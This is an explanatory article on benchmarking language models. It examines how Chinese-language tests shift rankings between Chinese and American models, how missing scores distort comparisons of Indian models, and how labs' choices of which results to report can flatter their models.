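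## Chinese-language tests in comparisons of Chinese and American models

Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese labs, but the index that ranked them in the last section is mostly in English. Chinese labs also test their models in Chinese, and including those results in an average can change which model leads. For example, in DeepSeek's release table for V3, the model is nearly tied with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the English tests. Adding the three Chinese tests puts DeepSeek-V3 more than two points ahead. Part of that lead reflects knowledge that users in China need, so leaving out the Chinese tests isn't automatically fairer.

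### What the Chinese tests measure

Of the four well-known Chinese tests DeepSeek used for V3, CLUEWSC is the closest to a pure language test. It is a Chinese version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known English example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the model must decide whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. The Chinese version requires a command of Chinese and some common sense, but little knowledge about China.

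*C-EVAL*, published by Huang, Bai and colleagues in 2023, presents an exam of 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, taken mostly from mock exams and ranging from middle school to professional qualifications. About a third of the questions are in science, technology and mathematics, where the right answers are mostly the same in every country. Others cover Mao Zedong Thought, Chinese law or the qualifying exam for tour guides. The paper argues that even well-translated English tests would not be enough, because a model for Chinese users should know Chinese culture, history and law.

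CMMLU has a similar format, with 11,528 questions in 67 subjects. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CMMLU*, class 15 or 16 of these subjects as specific to China (the paper gives both numbers), meaning that the subject doesn't exist elsewhere or that its correct answers may differ in other places. For example, a correct answer about driving rules in China can be wrong in Britain. The China-specific subjects contain about 22% of the questions. The other subjects range from genetics to world religions.

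*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests recall of facts with 3,000 short questions, each with a single correct answer. Chinese culture is one of its six topics. Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4o grades the answers.

### Reading Chinese and knowing China

A model can read Chinese well and still do badly on Chinese exams. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows this in a comparison of base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. DeepSeek tested its own model and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the same evaluation software.

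| Test | What it tests | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUEWSC | Pronouns | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |
| CMRC | Reading comprehension | 76.0 | 76.3 | +0.3 |
| C3 | Reading comprehension | 79.7 | 78.6 | −1.1 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions | 72.5 | 90.1 | +17.6 |
| CMMLU | Exam questions | 73.7 | 88.8 | +15.1 |
| CCPM | Classical poetry | 78.6 | 92.0 | +13.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in English | 84.4 | 87.1 | +2.7 |

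Llama reads modern Chinese about as well as DeepSeek-V3 and is only slightly worse on English exams, but it is far worse on Chinese exams and poetry. An average of Chinese tests could therefore show either a tie or a lead of about 15 points for DeepSeek-V3, depending on which tests it included.

*LongBench Pro* (2026), which tests models on long documents in English and Chinese, also suggests that language alone makes little difference to strong models' scores. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores in the two languages differ by 0.1 points, GPT-5's by 1.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 2.1. GPT-5 leads Gemini in one language and trails it in the other, while DeepSeek is more than four points behind the leader in both.

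### DeepSeek-V3 with and without the Chinese rows

DeepSeek's table for the finished chat model divides the tests into four labelled groups: English, code, math and Chinese. The English and Chinese groups contain these scores:

| Group | Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | MMLU | 88.5 | 88.3 | +0.2 |
| English | MMLU-Redux | 89.1 | 88.9 | +0.2 |
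| English | MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 78.0 | −2.1 |
| English | DROP | 91.6 | 88.3 | +3.3 |
| English | IF-Eval | 86.1 | 86.5 | −0.4 |
| English | GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 65.0 | −5.9 |
| English | SimpleQA | 24.9 | 28.4 | −3.5 |
| English | FRAMES | 73.3 | 72.5 | +0.8 |
| English | LongBench v2 | 48.7 | 41.0 | +7.7 |
| Chinese | CLUEWSC | 90.9 | 85.4 | +5.5 |
| Chinese | C-Eval | 86.5 | 76.7 | +9.8 |
| Chinese | Chinese SimpleQA | 64.8 | 51.3 | +13.5 |

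The gaps on the nine English tests add up to 0.3 points, so DeepSeek-V3's average is ahead by 0.03. The three Chinese tests add 28.8 points to the total, which raises the average lead across all twelve tests to 2.4. The same calculation for three other models in the table changes the order twice.

| Average | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
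| Nine English tests | 70.8 | 70.8 | 70.3 | 66.3 | 63.4 |
| Three Chinese tests | 80.7 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 65.5 | 75.3 |
| All twelve | 73.3 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 66.1 | 66.4 |

Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, goes from 2.9 points behind Llama to 0.2 ahead when three of the twelve tests are in Chinese. Those three tests make up 25% of the average, and the order changes at about 23%. GPT-4o also passes Claude, although both are American.

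DeepSeek labelled the Chinese rows but didn't publish any of these averages or an overall score for the table, so a reader who averages all twelve rows is choosing to give Chinese a quarter of the weight. That choice matters less when the code and math groups are included. DeepSeek-V3 leads Claude by 5.8 points over all 22 rows, and by 5.1 without the rows labelled Chinese. Its largest leads are on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, and on a Chinese school mathematics olympiad that DeepSeek files under math.

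SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA are best kept or dropped together. DeepSeek says it devoted more of V3's training to Chinese knowledge, which helped on the Chinese test and partly explains its weak result on the English one. An average that includes only the English test reflects the harm from that choice but not the benefit. With both dropped, DeepSeek-V3 leads Claude by 0.5 points on the remaining English tests.

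Claude's low score on Chinese SimpleQA probably reflects unanswered questions as well as missing knowledge. When He and colleagues ran the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 27.4% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1.4%. Claude got 46.2% of all questions right and GPT-4o 59.3%, but on the questions they attempted, Claude was slightly more accurate, at 63.6% to 60.1%. This doesn't show that Claude knew more, because a model that skips hard questions will look more accurate on the rest. DeepSeek reports the share of all questions answered correctly, which treats a refusal like a wrong answer.

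### A 2026 table with one Chinese test

DeepSeek no longer groups Chinese tests separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its next main model, lists Chinese SimpleQA among the knowledge and reasoning tests, whereas the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, has a Korean category. The scores below are from *DeepSeek V4*, a third-party copy of the results, except for V4-Pro's 37.7 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is from handyai's *Model Drop*.

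| Test | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 57.9 | 75.6 | 46.2 | 45.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.1 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 93.0 |
| HLE | 37.7 | 44.4 | 40.0 | 39.8 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 84.4 | 85.9 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Average without Chinese SimpleQA | 68.30 | 76.33 | 66.65 | 66.40 |
| Average with Chinese SimpleQA | 71.52 | 78.24 | 68.60 | 68.48 |

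This time, including the Chinese test doesn't change the order. It increases V4-Pro's lead over Opus 4.6 from 1.7 points to 2.9 and reduces its deficit to Gemini from 8.0 to 6.7. But the comparison uses only five rows of a longer table. DeepSeek lists 22 benchmarks in its set-up, and in a plain average of 22 percentage scores, V4-Pro's 8-point lead over Opus 4.6 on Chinese SimpleQA would contribute less than 0.4 points to the difference between their averages.

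The English recall test, SimpleQA-Verified, has a larger effect than Chinese SimpleQA. Opus 4.6 leads V4-Pro by 1.7 points on the other three English tests. Adding SimpleQA-Verified puts V4-Pro ahead by 1.7 points, and adding Chinese SimpleQA instead puts it ahead by 0.7. V4-Pro overtakes Opus 4.6 in both cases because it recalls more facts in both languages.

The Chinese test also doesn't help Chinese models as a group. Google's Gemini has the best score on it, and two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 (75.9) and GLM-5.1 (75.0), score below all three American models.

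### The Hong Kong comparison in two languages

Release tables usually include only a few Chinese-language tests, so they can't show how a full set would rank the models. Li, Jiang and Liu (2025), in *AI Development and Innovation*, ran separate evaluations of models from GPT-4 Turbo's generation, testing 16 in English and 14 in Chinese.

Each evaluation had more than 1,000 prompts in three areas. Nine experts from Hong Kong, mainland China, the US and Singapore set the weights, which came to 40.56% for language proficiency, 32.22% for subject knowledge and 27.22% for safety. Twelve human judges rated the open-ended answers in English, and 15 rated those in Chinese. The multiple-choice questions had fixed answers.

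| Model | Developer's country | English score | Chinese score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | US | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4 | US | 73.7 | 70.0 |
| Ernie-Bot 4 | China | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | US | 70.3 | 57.4 |
| Tongyi Qianwen 2 | China | 67.9 | 73.0 |
| Spark 3 | China | 61.5 | 69.1 |

The questions and judges differed between the languages, so GPT-4 Turbo's drop from 82.9 in English to 73.7 in Chinese doesn't mean that its Chinese is nine points worse. The gaps between models are more informative. Ernie-Bot 4, from the Chinese company Baidu, is 9.6 points behind GPT-4 Turbo in English and 0.9 ahead in Chinese. Ernie-Bot 4 would beat GPT-4 Turbo on a weighted average of the two scores only if Chinese had more than 91% of the weight.

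The authors attribute Ernie-Bot 4's overall lead in Chinese mainly to subject knowledge. On Chinese secondary-school questions, it averaged 79% and Tongyi Qianwen 2 averaged 85%, compared with 71% for GPT-4 Turbo. However, the judges rated GPT-4 Turbo highest for language proficiency, followed by GPT-4, and the three GPT models took the top three places in advanced tasks such as role-playing.

Knowledge of China can't be the whole explanation, though, because the largest gap was in chemistry, where Ernie-Bot 4 scored 81% and GPT-4 Turbo 58%. In mathematics the scores were 57% and 45%, in history 93% and 86%, and in geography 80% and 79%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 88% on the English chemistry test, so it was evidently fairly good at chemistry.

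The Chinese models may have been trained on more Chinese exam questions than the American models were. Their training data may even have included some of the questions in this test, since the researchers took questions from the 2023 high school entrance exams. Huang and colleagues had avoided national exams for C-Eval because such questions circulate widely online and can end up in training data.

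### Two Chinese-language rankings with different winners

*Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 36 models on reasoning in Chinese. The University of Hong Kong team wrote or heavily adapted 90% of the questions, which reduces the risk that models had seen them in training. Thirty-eight postgraduate researchers conducted the evaluation and scored the answers for accuracy, logic and concision.

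| Model | Basic logic | Reasoning in context | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) | 95 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-5 (Auto) | 94 | 89 | 91.5 |
| o3 | 97 | 85 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84 | 92 | 88 |

The overall score matches the plain average of the two categories. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, came first overall without leading either category, because it was close to the top in both. OpenAI's o3 would have finished ahead of Doubao if reasoning in context had counted for less than a quarter of the overall score. The team also noticed that GPT-5 (Auto), which switches extended reasoning on or off automatically, sometimes answered hard questions without it and made mistakes as a result.

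The team's follow-up, *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* (2025), kept the Chinese-language setting but used harder tasks. It covered 37 models, including GPT-5 in a fixed "thinking" mode that was absent from the earlier ranking. On olympiad-level mathematics, GPT-5 (Thinking) scored 48, Gemini 2.5 Pro 44 and o3 38. The best Chinese models, Qwen 3 (Thinking) and Step R1-V-Mini, each scored 28, and Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) tied for 17th with 20. On tasks combining text and images, GPT-5 (Thinking) led with 91, and Doubao tied for fourth with 85.

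Doubao fell from 1st to 17th when the tasks changed but the language stayed Chinese. A headline that a Chinese or American model "leads in Chinese" therefore omits an important detail, which is the set of tasks the model was tested on.

### An American lead on a Chinese leaderboard

SuperCLUE is a Chinese organization that ranks models on its own Chinese-language tests. The Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured*, a US think tank's analysis of SuperCLUE's October 2024 report, describes different leaders in different areas:

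| Area | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | o1-preview, 86.07 | (no score given) |
| Humanities | ChatGPT-4o-latest, 77.10 | 76.96 |
| Models with up to about 10 billion parameters | Gemma-2-9b-it, 55.48 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 60.61 |

The release of OpenAI's o1-preview had widened the American lead to 8.19%, but small Chinese models scored an average of 7.14 points higher than small foreign models. A buyer who wants the strongest model and one who needs a model that runs on a phone could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same report.

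The Jamestown analysis argues that Chinese models excel on benchmarks tailored to their strengths. The SuperCLUE results only partly support this. The small Chinese models' lead fits the argument. However, an American model led in science and technology, and the two sides were nearly tied in the humanities, where familiarity with Chinese culture should help most. The analysis itself notes that Western models were consistently ahead in difficult reasoning, even in Chinese.

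### Do Chinese tests favour Chinese models?

Chinese models don't always lead on Chinese-language tests. In the first C-Eval results, from 2023, GPT-4 scored 66.4%, ChatGPT 51.0% and Anthropic's Claude-v1.3 50.5%, while the best Chinese model tested, GLM-130B, scored 44.0%. However, Huang and colleagues left out commercial models from Baidu, Alibaba and iFlytek because they didn't have permission to test them and publish the results.

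Even so, the choice of subject made a large difference. GLM-130B was 12.3 points behind ChatGPT in science and technology but only 2.2 behind in social science and 1.1 in the humanities. On CMMLU, GPT-4 similarly led Baichuan2-13B, a much smaller Chinese model, by 16.9 points in science and technology but only 2.6 in the China-specific subjects. Baichuan2-13B was ahead in eight of the 67 subjects, six of them China-specific. The split was even sharper on Chinese SimpleQA, where OpenAI's o1-preview came first overall but ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k beat it by 16 points on Chinese culture.

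Chinese models can therefore do relatively better on Chinese-language tests without outscoring American models. In 2023, this advantage only narrowed GPT-4's lead. By December 2024, the best Chinese models had caught up on English tests, and a similar advantage put them ahead on Chinese ones. DeepSeek-V3 led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.2 points on MMLU, which is in English, and by 9.8 on C-Eval, which is in Chinese. It trailed GPT-4o by 13.3 points on SimpleQA but led it by 5.5 on Chinese SimpleQA.

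These shifts show that the tests require different knowledge, but they don't show that the Chinese tests are biased. For a user in Shanghai who asks about Chinese tax law, knowledge of China is part of what makes a model good. An average is misleading if it weights that knowledge more or less heavily than the reader needs and is presented as a measure of general ability.

English-only averages have the same problem, because they give every other language zero weight. English tests aren't culturally neutral either. Li and colleagues describe MMLU as biased towards Western and specifically American culture, and consider this a reason not to simply translate it. A table that labels C-Eval "Chinese" and MMLU "general knowledge" hides that both tests reflect where they were made. Artificial Analysis avoids part of this problem by stating that its main index is primarily English and publishing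 multilingual results separately.

### How much should each language count?

One answer is to weight each language by the share of intended users who write in it. This works well for a company that knows its customers. If 80% of them wrote in Chinese, GPT-4 Turbo would still beat Ernie-Bot 4 by 1.2 points on the Hong Kong scores, because its lead in English is much larger than its deficit in Chinese. But the language people write in doesn't determine what they need to know. A programmer who asks about Python in Chinese needs a model that reads Chinese, but it doesn't have to know classical poetry. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 were level on the pronoun and reading tests, which are more relevant to that user than CCPM.

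Averaging over many languages suits a product with users worldwide and keeps any one country's tests from dominating. With 16 equally weighted languages, each makes up about 6% of the average, so Chinese counts no more than a language with a hundredth as many speakers. Such averages tend to rely on translated questions, which are easier to compare across languages but leave out most local knowledge. On the non-English version of MMLU, DeepSeek-V3's base model led Llama by 5.6 points, about a third of its lead on CMMLU.

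Separate scores for each language are probably the best default for a published comparison, because readers can apply their own weights to them, which they can't do with a single combined score. But this requires a complete set of results in each language, which the Hong Kong study lacks. It reports only English scores for Gemini Pro and Claude 2, and its Chinese evaluation replaces Llama 2 with a smaller version adapted to Chinese. Readers who want to average the two languages have to leave those models out or guess the missing scores.

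## Indian models and the problem of missing scores

The Hong Kong study lacks scores for only a few models. When researchers compare Indian models with the leading American and Chinese ones, most of the table is empty. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected published scores in August 2026 for three groups of models:

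- **Frontier models:** GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.
- **Mid-sized models:** Inkling, Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron 3 Super, which use between 12 and 50 billion parameters at each step of an answer.
- **Indian models:** Sarvam-105B and Sarvam-30B from the company Sarvam AI, Param2 from the BharatGen project at IIT Bombay, and Krutrim-2 from Krutrim AI. Sarvam-105B uses about 10 billion parameters at each step.

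Agarwal and Jain ran no tests themselves. Their tables list the best published score in each group, and these are 13 of the rows:

| Test | What it tests | Best frontier model | Best mid-sized model | Best Indian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | Not reported | Not reported | Sarvam-105B, 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | Not reported | Not reported | Sarvam-105B, 98.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | Claude Opus 5, 91.6 | Not reported | Sarvam-105B, 81.7 |
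| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | GPT-5.6 Sol, 94.1 | Inkling, 87.2 | Sarvam-105B, 78.7 |
| HLE | Expert questions | Claude Opus 5, 64.7 | Inkling, 46.0 | Sarvam-105B, 11.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol, 92.5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | Claude Opus 5, 30.2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| HumanEval | Short programs | Not reported | Not reported | Sarvam-30B, 92.1 |
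| MBPP | Short programs | Not reported | Not reported | Sarvam-30B, 92.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition programming | GPT-5.6 Sol, 82.6 | Not reported | Sarvam-105B, 71.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 | Inkling, 63.8 | Not reported |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | Claude Opus 5, 79.2 | Inkling, 54.3 | Not reported |
| BrowseComp | Web research | Kimi K3, 91.2 | Inkling, 77.1 | Sarvam-105B, 49.5 |

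The full assessment covers 30 tests, not counting those for Indian languages. Frontier models have scores on 23 of them and Indian models on nine, but only five tests have both. The four highest Indian scores are on MATH-500, MBPP, HumanEval and MMLU, where no frontier model has a score. Agarwal and Jain regard these tests as saturated or close to it. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* is consistent with this view, listing MATH-500 scores between 97.0 and 98.6 for Sarvam-105B and three rival models.

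### What "not reported" can mean

Agarwal and Jain don't convert missing scores into numbers. "Not reported" means only that they found no public score for any model in the group. The developer may not have run the test, may have run it without publishing the result, or may have left it out for strategic reasons. The test may also not apply to the model. Agarwal and Jain mark Varya, an Indian system that generates video, "not applicable" on video-understanding tests, because a zero would imply that it had taken the tests and failed.

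Frontier labs may have stopped reporting MMLU because it is saturated, but Agarwal and Jain warn that a developer may also drop a test because of its cost or to make a model look better. They apply the same caution to Indian developers. For example, no Indian model in the survey has a published cybersecurity score. They conclude that there is too little evidence for a comparison, not that Indian models are weak at cybersecurity.

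They also rate how well each area is tested, on their own scale of 0 to 8. General-purpose ability gets 7 and cybersecurity gets 2. Missing Indian scores lower an area's rating, so they stress that the scale measures test coverage, not ability.

The survey also omits a public score. Agarwal and Jain write that Anthropic publishes no result on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives 68.8% on version 1.1. This omission is harmless because GPT-5.6 Sol's 73.0 would still be the best score.

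Agarwal and Jain find no published Indian results in agentic coding and say they can't tell whether this reflects a lack of ability or a lack of reporting. A more important omission is that they didn't survey SWE-bench Verified, on which Sarvam AI reports 45.0% for Sarvam-105B and Anthropic reports 96.0% for Opus 5. The two companies used different set-ups, and exposure to the answers in training may have raised either score. Even so, the 51-point gap is some evidence of a real difference in ability.

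### Indian-language tests don't fill the hole

Tests in Indian languages could show strengths that the English tests miss, as C-Eval and CMMLU do for Chinese models, but no Indian test is used as widely across models. According to Agarwal and Jain, Sarvam-105B has results on IndiVibe, Sarvam-30B on IndiVibe and MILU, and Krutrim-2 on BharatBench. Param2 has results on six other tests, several of them Indian-language versions of English benchmarks, but it has no MILU score, although its predecessor was tested on MILU. Another test, IndicParam, covers both Sarvam-30B and Param2, but some of its authors belong to BharatGen, which developed Param2.

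MILU may be the best starting point for a shared test. It covers ten Indian languages and English, and includes questions about local culture. Anthropic already reports MILU results for Opus 5, although Agarwal and Jain describe Indian languages as the one area without a global equivalent.

Some Indian-language results can't be averaged directly with other percentage scores. Sarvam AI built a test from 110 English prompts, translated into 22 Indian languages and written in both native and Latin script. Google's Gemini 3 compares pairs of answers and picks the better one. Sarvam-105B wins 90% of these comparisons on average, but that figure depends on which models it was compared with and isn't the share of its answers that were correct.

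### One missing score and three winners

Agarwal and Jain publish no average, and their table shows why that was sensible. On the seven general-purpose tests, which are the first seven rows above, Sarvam-105B averages 72.2 over its five scores and Inkling 66.6 over its two. Sarvam-105B would therefore rank higher, although Inkling beats it on both of the tests they share. On those two tests, Sarvam-105B averages only 45.0. (HLE may exaggerate the gap. Agarwal and Jain label that row "with tools", but Sarvam AI's own table doesn't say that its model used any.)

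There are three basic ways to average an incomplete table. In the following invented example, model A lacks one score.

| Invented test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test 1 | 90 | 92 | 86 |
| Old test 2 | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| New test | Not reported | 40 | 60 |

Each method puts a different model first:

| Treatment of the missing score | Model A | Model B | Model C | Leader |
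|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average whatever each model has | 85.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 | A |
| Use only the common set (the two old tests) | 85.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 | B |
| Fill in 50, the average of the other two models | 73.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | C |

### Averaging whatever each model has

A comes first under this method because it avoided the hard test. If a model has an average of m over k tests, adding a score of x changes that average by

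**(x − m) / (k + 1)**

Any score below a model's own average therefore lowers that average, even if no other model did better on the test. C has the best result on the new test, but its developer could raise C's average from 76 to 84 by not publishing that result. Developers thus have an incentive to leave out hard tests, as well as tests on which their model does worse than its rivals.

Statisticians have met the same problem in country rankings. The Global Innovation Index ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators and doesn't estimate missing data. The European Commission's audit of the index, *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025), calls this "shadow" imputation, because ignoring a missing value has the same effect as filling it with the average of the values that are present. In the example, this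 gives A an implied score of 85 on a test where the best published score is 60.

An earlier audit of the index, published by the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO, 2022), noted that this practice might encourage economies not to report low values. After 15 editions, the team behind the index had found no sign that any economy was doing so deliberately. AI labs have a more direct opportunity to withhold low scores, since they often run the tests themselves and see the results before deciding what to publish.

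The distortion can occur even when no one chooses benchmarks strategically. Sarvam AI compares Sarvam-30B with other models on 15 tests but gives no score for Google's Gemma 27B on eight of them, explaining that Gemma isn't a reasoning or agentic model. The averages of the available scores are nearly equal, at 69.3 for Gemma and 68.9 for Sarvam-30B. On the seven tests they share, Sarvam-30B averages 80.8 and scores higher than Gemma on six.

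### Using only the common set

The common set avoids this distortion because every model faces the same tests. On the three general-purpose tests with both frontier and Indian scores, the best frontier scores average 83.5 and Sarvam-105B averages 57.2. Averaging all the available general-purpose scores instead gives 74.6 and 72.2, which hides nearly all of the difference. (The frontier figures combine the best results of two models, so no single model necessarily reaches them.)

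But the common set shrinks as more models join the comparison. All three groups have scores on only three of the 30 tests: GPQA Diamond, HLE and BrowseComp. Krutrim-2 has scores on MMLU, HumanEval and BharatBench, but Agarwal and Jain list no frontier scores on those tests, so Krutrim-2 and the frontier models have no common set. Someone who wants an average then has to drop one or the other. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* that discarding models or tasks in this way can itself bias a comparison.

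A developer can also influence the common set by not reporting a score on a test, because that removes the test from the comparison for every model. In the invented example, A's missing score removes the only test on which C leads, and B benefits.

### Filling in the missing scores

The simplest way to fill in a missing score is with a zero. This gives developers no reason to hide a result, but it would also count Opus 5, which has no MMLU score, as having failed every question on MMLU. Using the average of the other models' scores is less harsh, but it is reasonable only if the model with the missing score is typical.

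A more careful approach is to predict a missing score from similar cases. Lagüera González and colleagues filled each missing value in the innovation index with the average for the ten economies with the most similar results on other indicators. They also tried a second statistical method. Neither method changed the overall ranking much, though a few economies moved a long way.

The index has far more complete data than the Indian comparison, and it includes only economies with data for at least 66% of the indicators in each half of the index. Before that rule took effect in 2016, the audit's range of plausible ranks was more than 20 places wide for over 40 economies. In 2025 the range was that wide for only seven. The Indian models together have scores on just 30% of the 30 tests, so a similar rule would exclude them.

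Predictions of the missing Indian scores would also be unreliable because most of those scores are on hard or agentic tests, while many of the published ones are on nearly saturated tests. In Sarvam AI's main table, Sarvam-105B scores highest of four models on both MMLU and MATH-500 but third on SWE-bench Verified.

Himmi and colleagues fill in a model's missing rank instead of its missing score. On the new test in the example, C beats B and A has no score. A could rank first, second or third, and the method treats these three possibilities as equally likely. A therefore gets one third of a win over C and two thirds of a win over B. Adding up the wins across all three tests gives B 4.3, C 2.7 and A 2.0, so B comes first.

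With this method, an untested model gets a middle place on average. A developer can still gain by hiding a result, but only if the model would have finished in the bottom half. But like the predictions and averages above, the method assumes that whether a score is missing is unrelated to how well the model would have done. If A's developer ran the new test, got a score of 30 and kept it private, filling in 50 gives A too high a score.

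Working out which missing score would change the ranking can be more informative. A needs more than 58 on the new test to overtake C in the three-test average, and the best published score is 60. A would therefore rank first only if it at least nearly matched the best model on a test it has no score for. Another remedy is stitching, which estimates model ability and test difficulty together.

### BenchLM's correction

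Public leaderboards must use one averaging method for all their models, so an error in it can affect many scores at once. In July 2026, the leaderboard BenchLM explained that its averaging had placed Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max below a cheaper model in the same family. The correction changed 170 scores.

BenchLM's account is evidence of what it changed, but it isn't evidence that the new order is right. A cheaper model can beat a more expensive one on some tests, so the odd ranking was a good reason to check the method but didn't prove the method wrong.

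## What labs choose to report, and whether it flatters them

Labs can leave low scores out of their release tables, just as they can in comparisons like the Indian one, but it is hard to tell how often they do. The best evidence would be the scores labs withheld, but outsiders rarely see those. Researchers have to look for indirect signs instead, such as whether models do better on the tests that labs report than on other tests.

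### Benchmarks in release reports

Labs have many benchmarks to choose from. The 61 developer reports that Akhtar and colleagues used for their saturation study, published between January 2022 and November 2025, together cover 190. A benchmark from this list had to appear in at least five reports to qualify for the study as widely used, so a test picked once to suit one model would not qualify.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used a lower threshold and a smaller sample. They took the release tables of five models from spring 2026 (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7) and kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least two. They reasoned that a test chosen independently by several developers counts as serious evidence of ability. But the choices aren't fully independent, because a lab that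 wants to compare its model with GPT-5.4 without running GPT-5.4 has to use tests on which OpenAI has published scores.

Wang and colleagues also merged related tests before looking for overlap, for example by treating every year of AIME, a mathematics competition, as one benchmark. That makes sense for finding popular tests, but two release tables that both include AIME may use different years and so have no score in common that a reader can compare.

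Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, took a fixed list of 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and checked which ones labs had reported for recent commercial releases. For nine of the releases in their table, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, labs reported only one or two of the 56, usually the general-knowledge test MMLU. Labs publish many results on tests outside this list, so the count doesn't measure how much they report, but it does suggest that they rarely report academic safety tests when they release a model.

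Independent testers fill many of the gaps, at least for famous models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of published results that covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It holds 213 results for GPT-5, from 19 organisations and on 118 benchmarks. Only 27 of those results (13%) come from OpenAI. Most models get far less attention. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the database, only one party has published a result.

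Few results come only from the developer. The share is highest on agentic tests (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and very low on safety tests (0.8%). The agentic figure matters most because these tests give the developer the most freedom in choosing tools, prompts and time limits. The database includes only what volunteers and automatic tools have collected, so the true shares may differ.

### Choices that readers usually accept

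Readers and rival labs generally accept that a developer chooses what to include in its own release table. Each common choice has an ordinary reason but can also favour the lab.

| What the lab chooses | Ordinary reason | How it can flatter the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Old tests are saturated or faulty, and new ones cost money to run | The lab leaves out tests on which its model trails |
| Settings, such as prompts, tools and reasoning effort | Customers will use the model in a similar way | The lab tunes the set-up for its own model only |
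| Rival models | Readers care about a few well-known models | The lab leaves out the strongest rival |
| Source of the rivals' scores | Copying a published score is cheap and respects the rival's own set-up | The copied score comes from an older or weaker set-up |

A lab may help its readers by dropping a faulty test. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent look for faulty tasks in 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major problems in 137 of the 500 questions it checked from Humanity's Last Exam, but in only 5 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Some of these reports are probably wrong. On three benchmarks with known faults, only 41% to 58% of the agent's findings clearly matched a known fault, although at least one of the lists used for matching was incomplete.

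Leaving out bad results can create a lead even if every published score is correct. Suppose two models are equally good on average, and the gap between their scores is normally distributed across tests, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one lab leaves out the 10% of tests on which its model does worst against the other, its model leads by an average of about 1 point. If the lab publishes only the half on which its model compares best, the lead grows to about 4 points.

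Selective reporting is especially effective at flattering a model when models that do well on one test tend to do badly on another. Refusal tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal tests measure whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Across 53 models, Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between the rankings on the two kinds of test. The developer of a very cautious model could therefore make it look good by reporting only its refusal scores, and the developer of a permissive model could do the same with over-refusal scores.

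Labs have less room to flatter their models by choosing among capability tests than among safety tests. On average, model rankings on two tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, had a correlation 0.29 higher than rankings on two tests of the same safety concept. Replacing one capability test with another is therefore less likely to rearrange the whole table, though it can still change the order of models with similar scores.

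A lab can make its model look better than it is by accident, just by reporting a standard benchmark. According to Desai and colleagues, the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6, was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. But model rankings by BBQ accuracy resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A new model may therefore appear less biased partly because it is better at reasoning.

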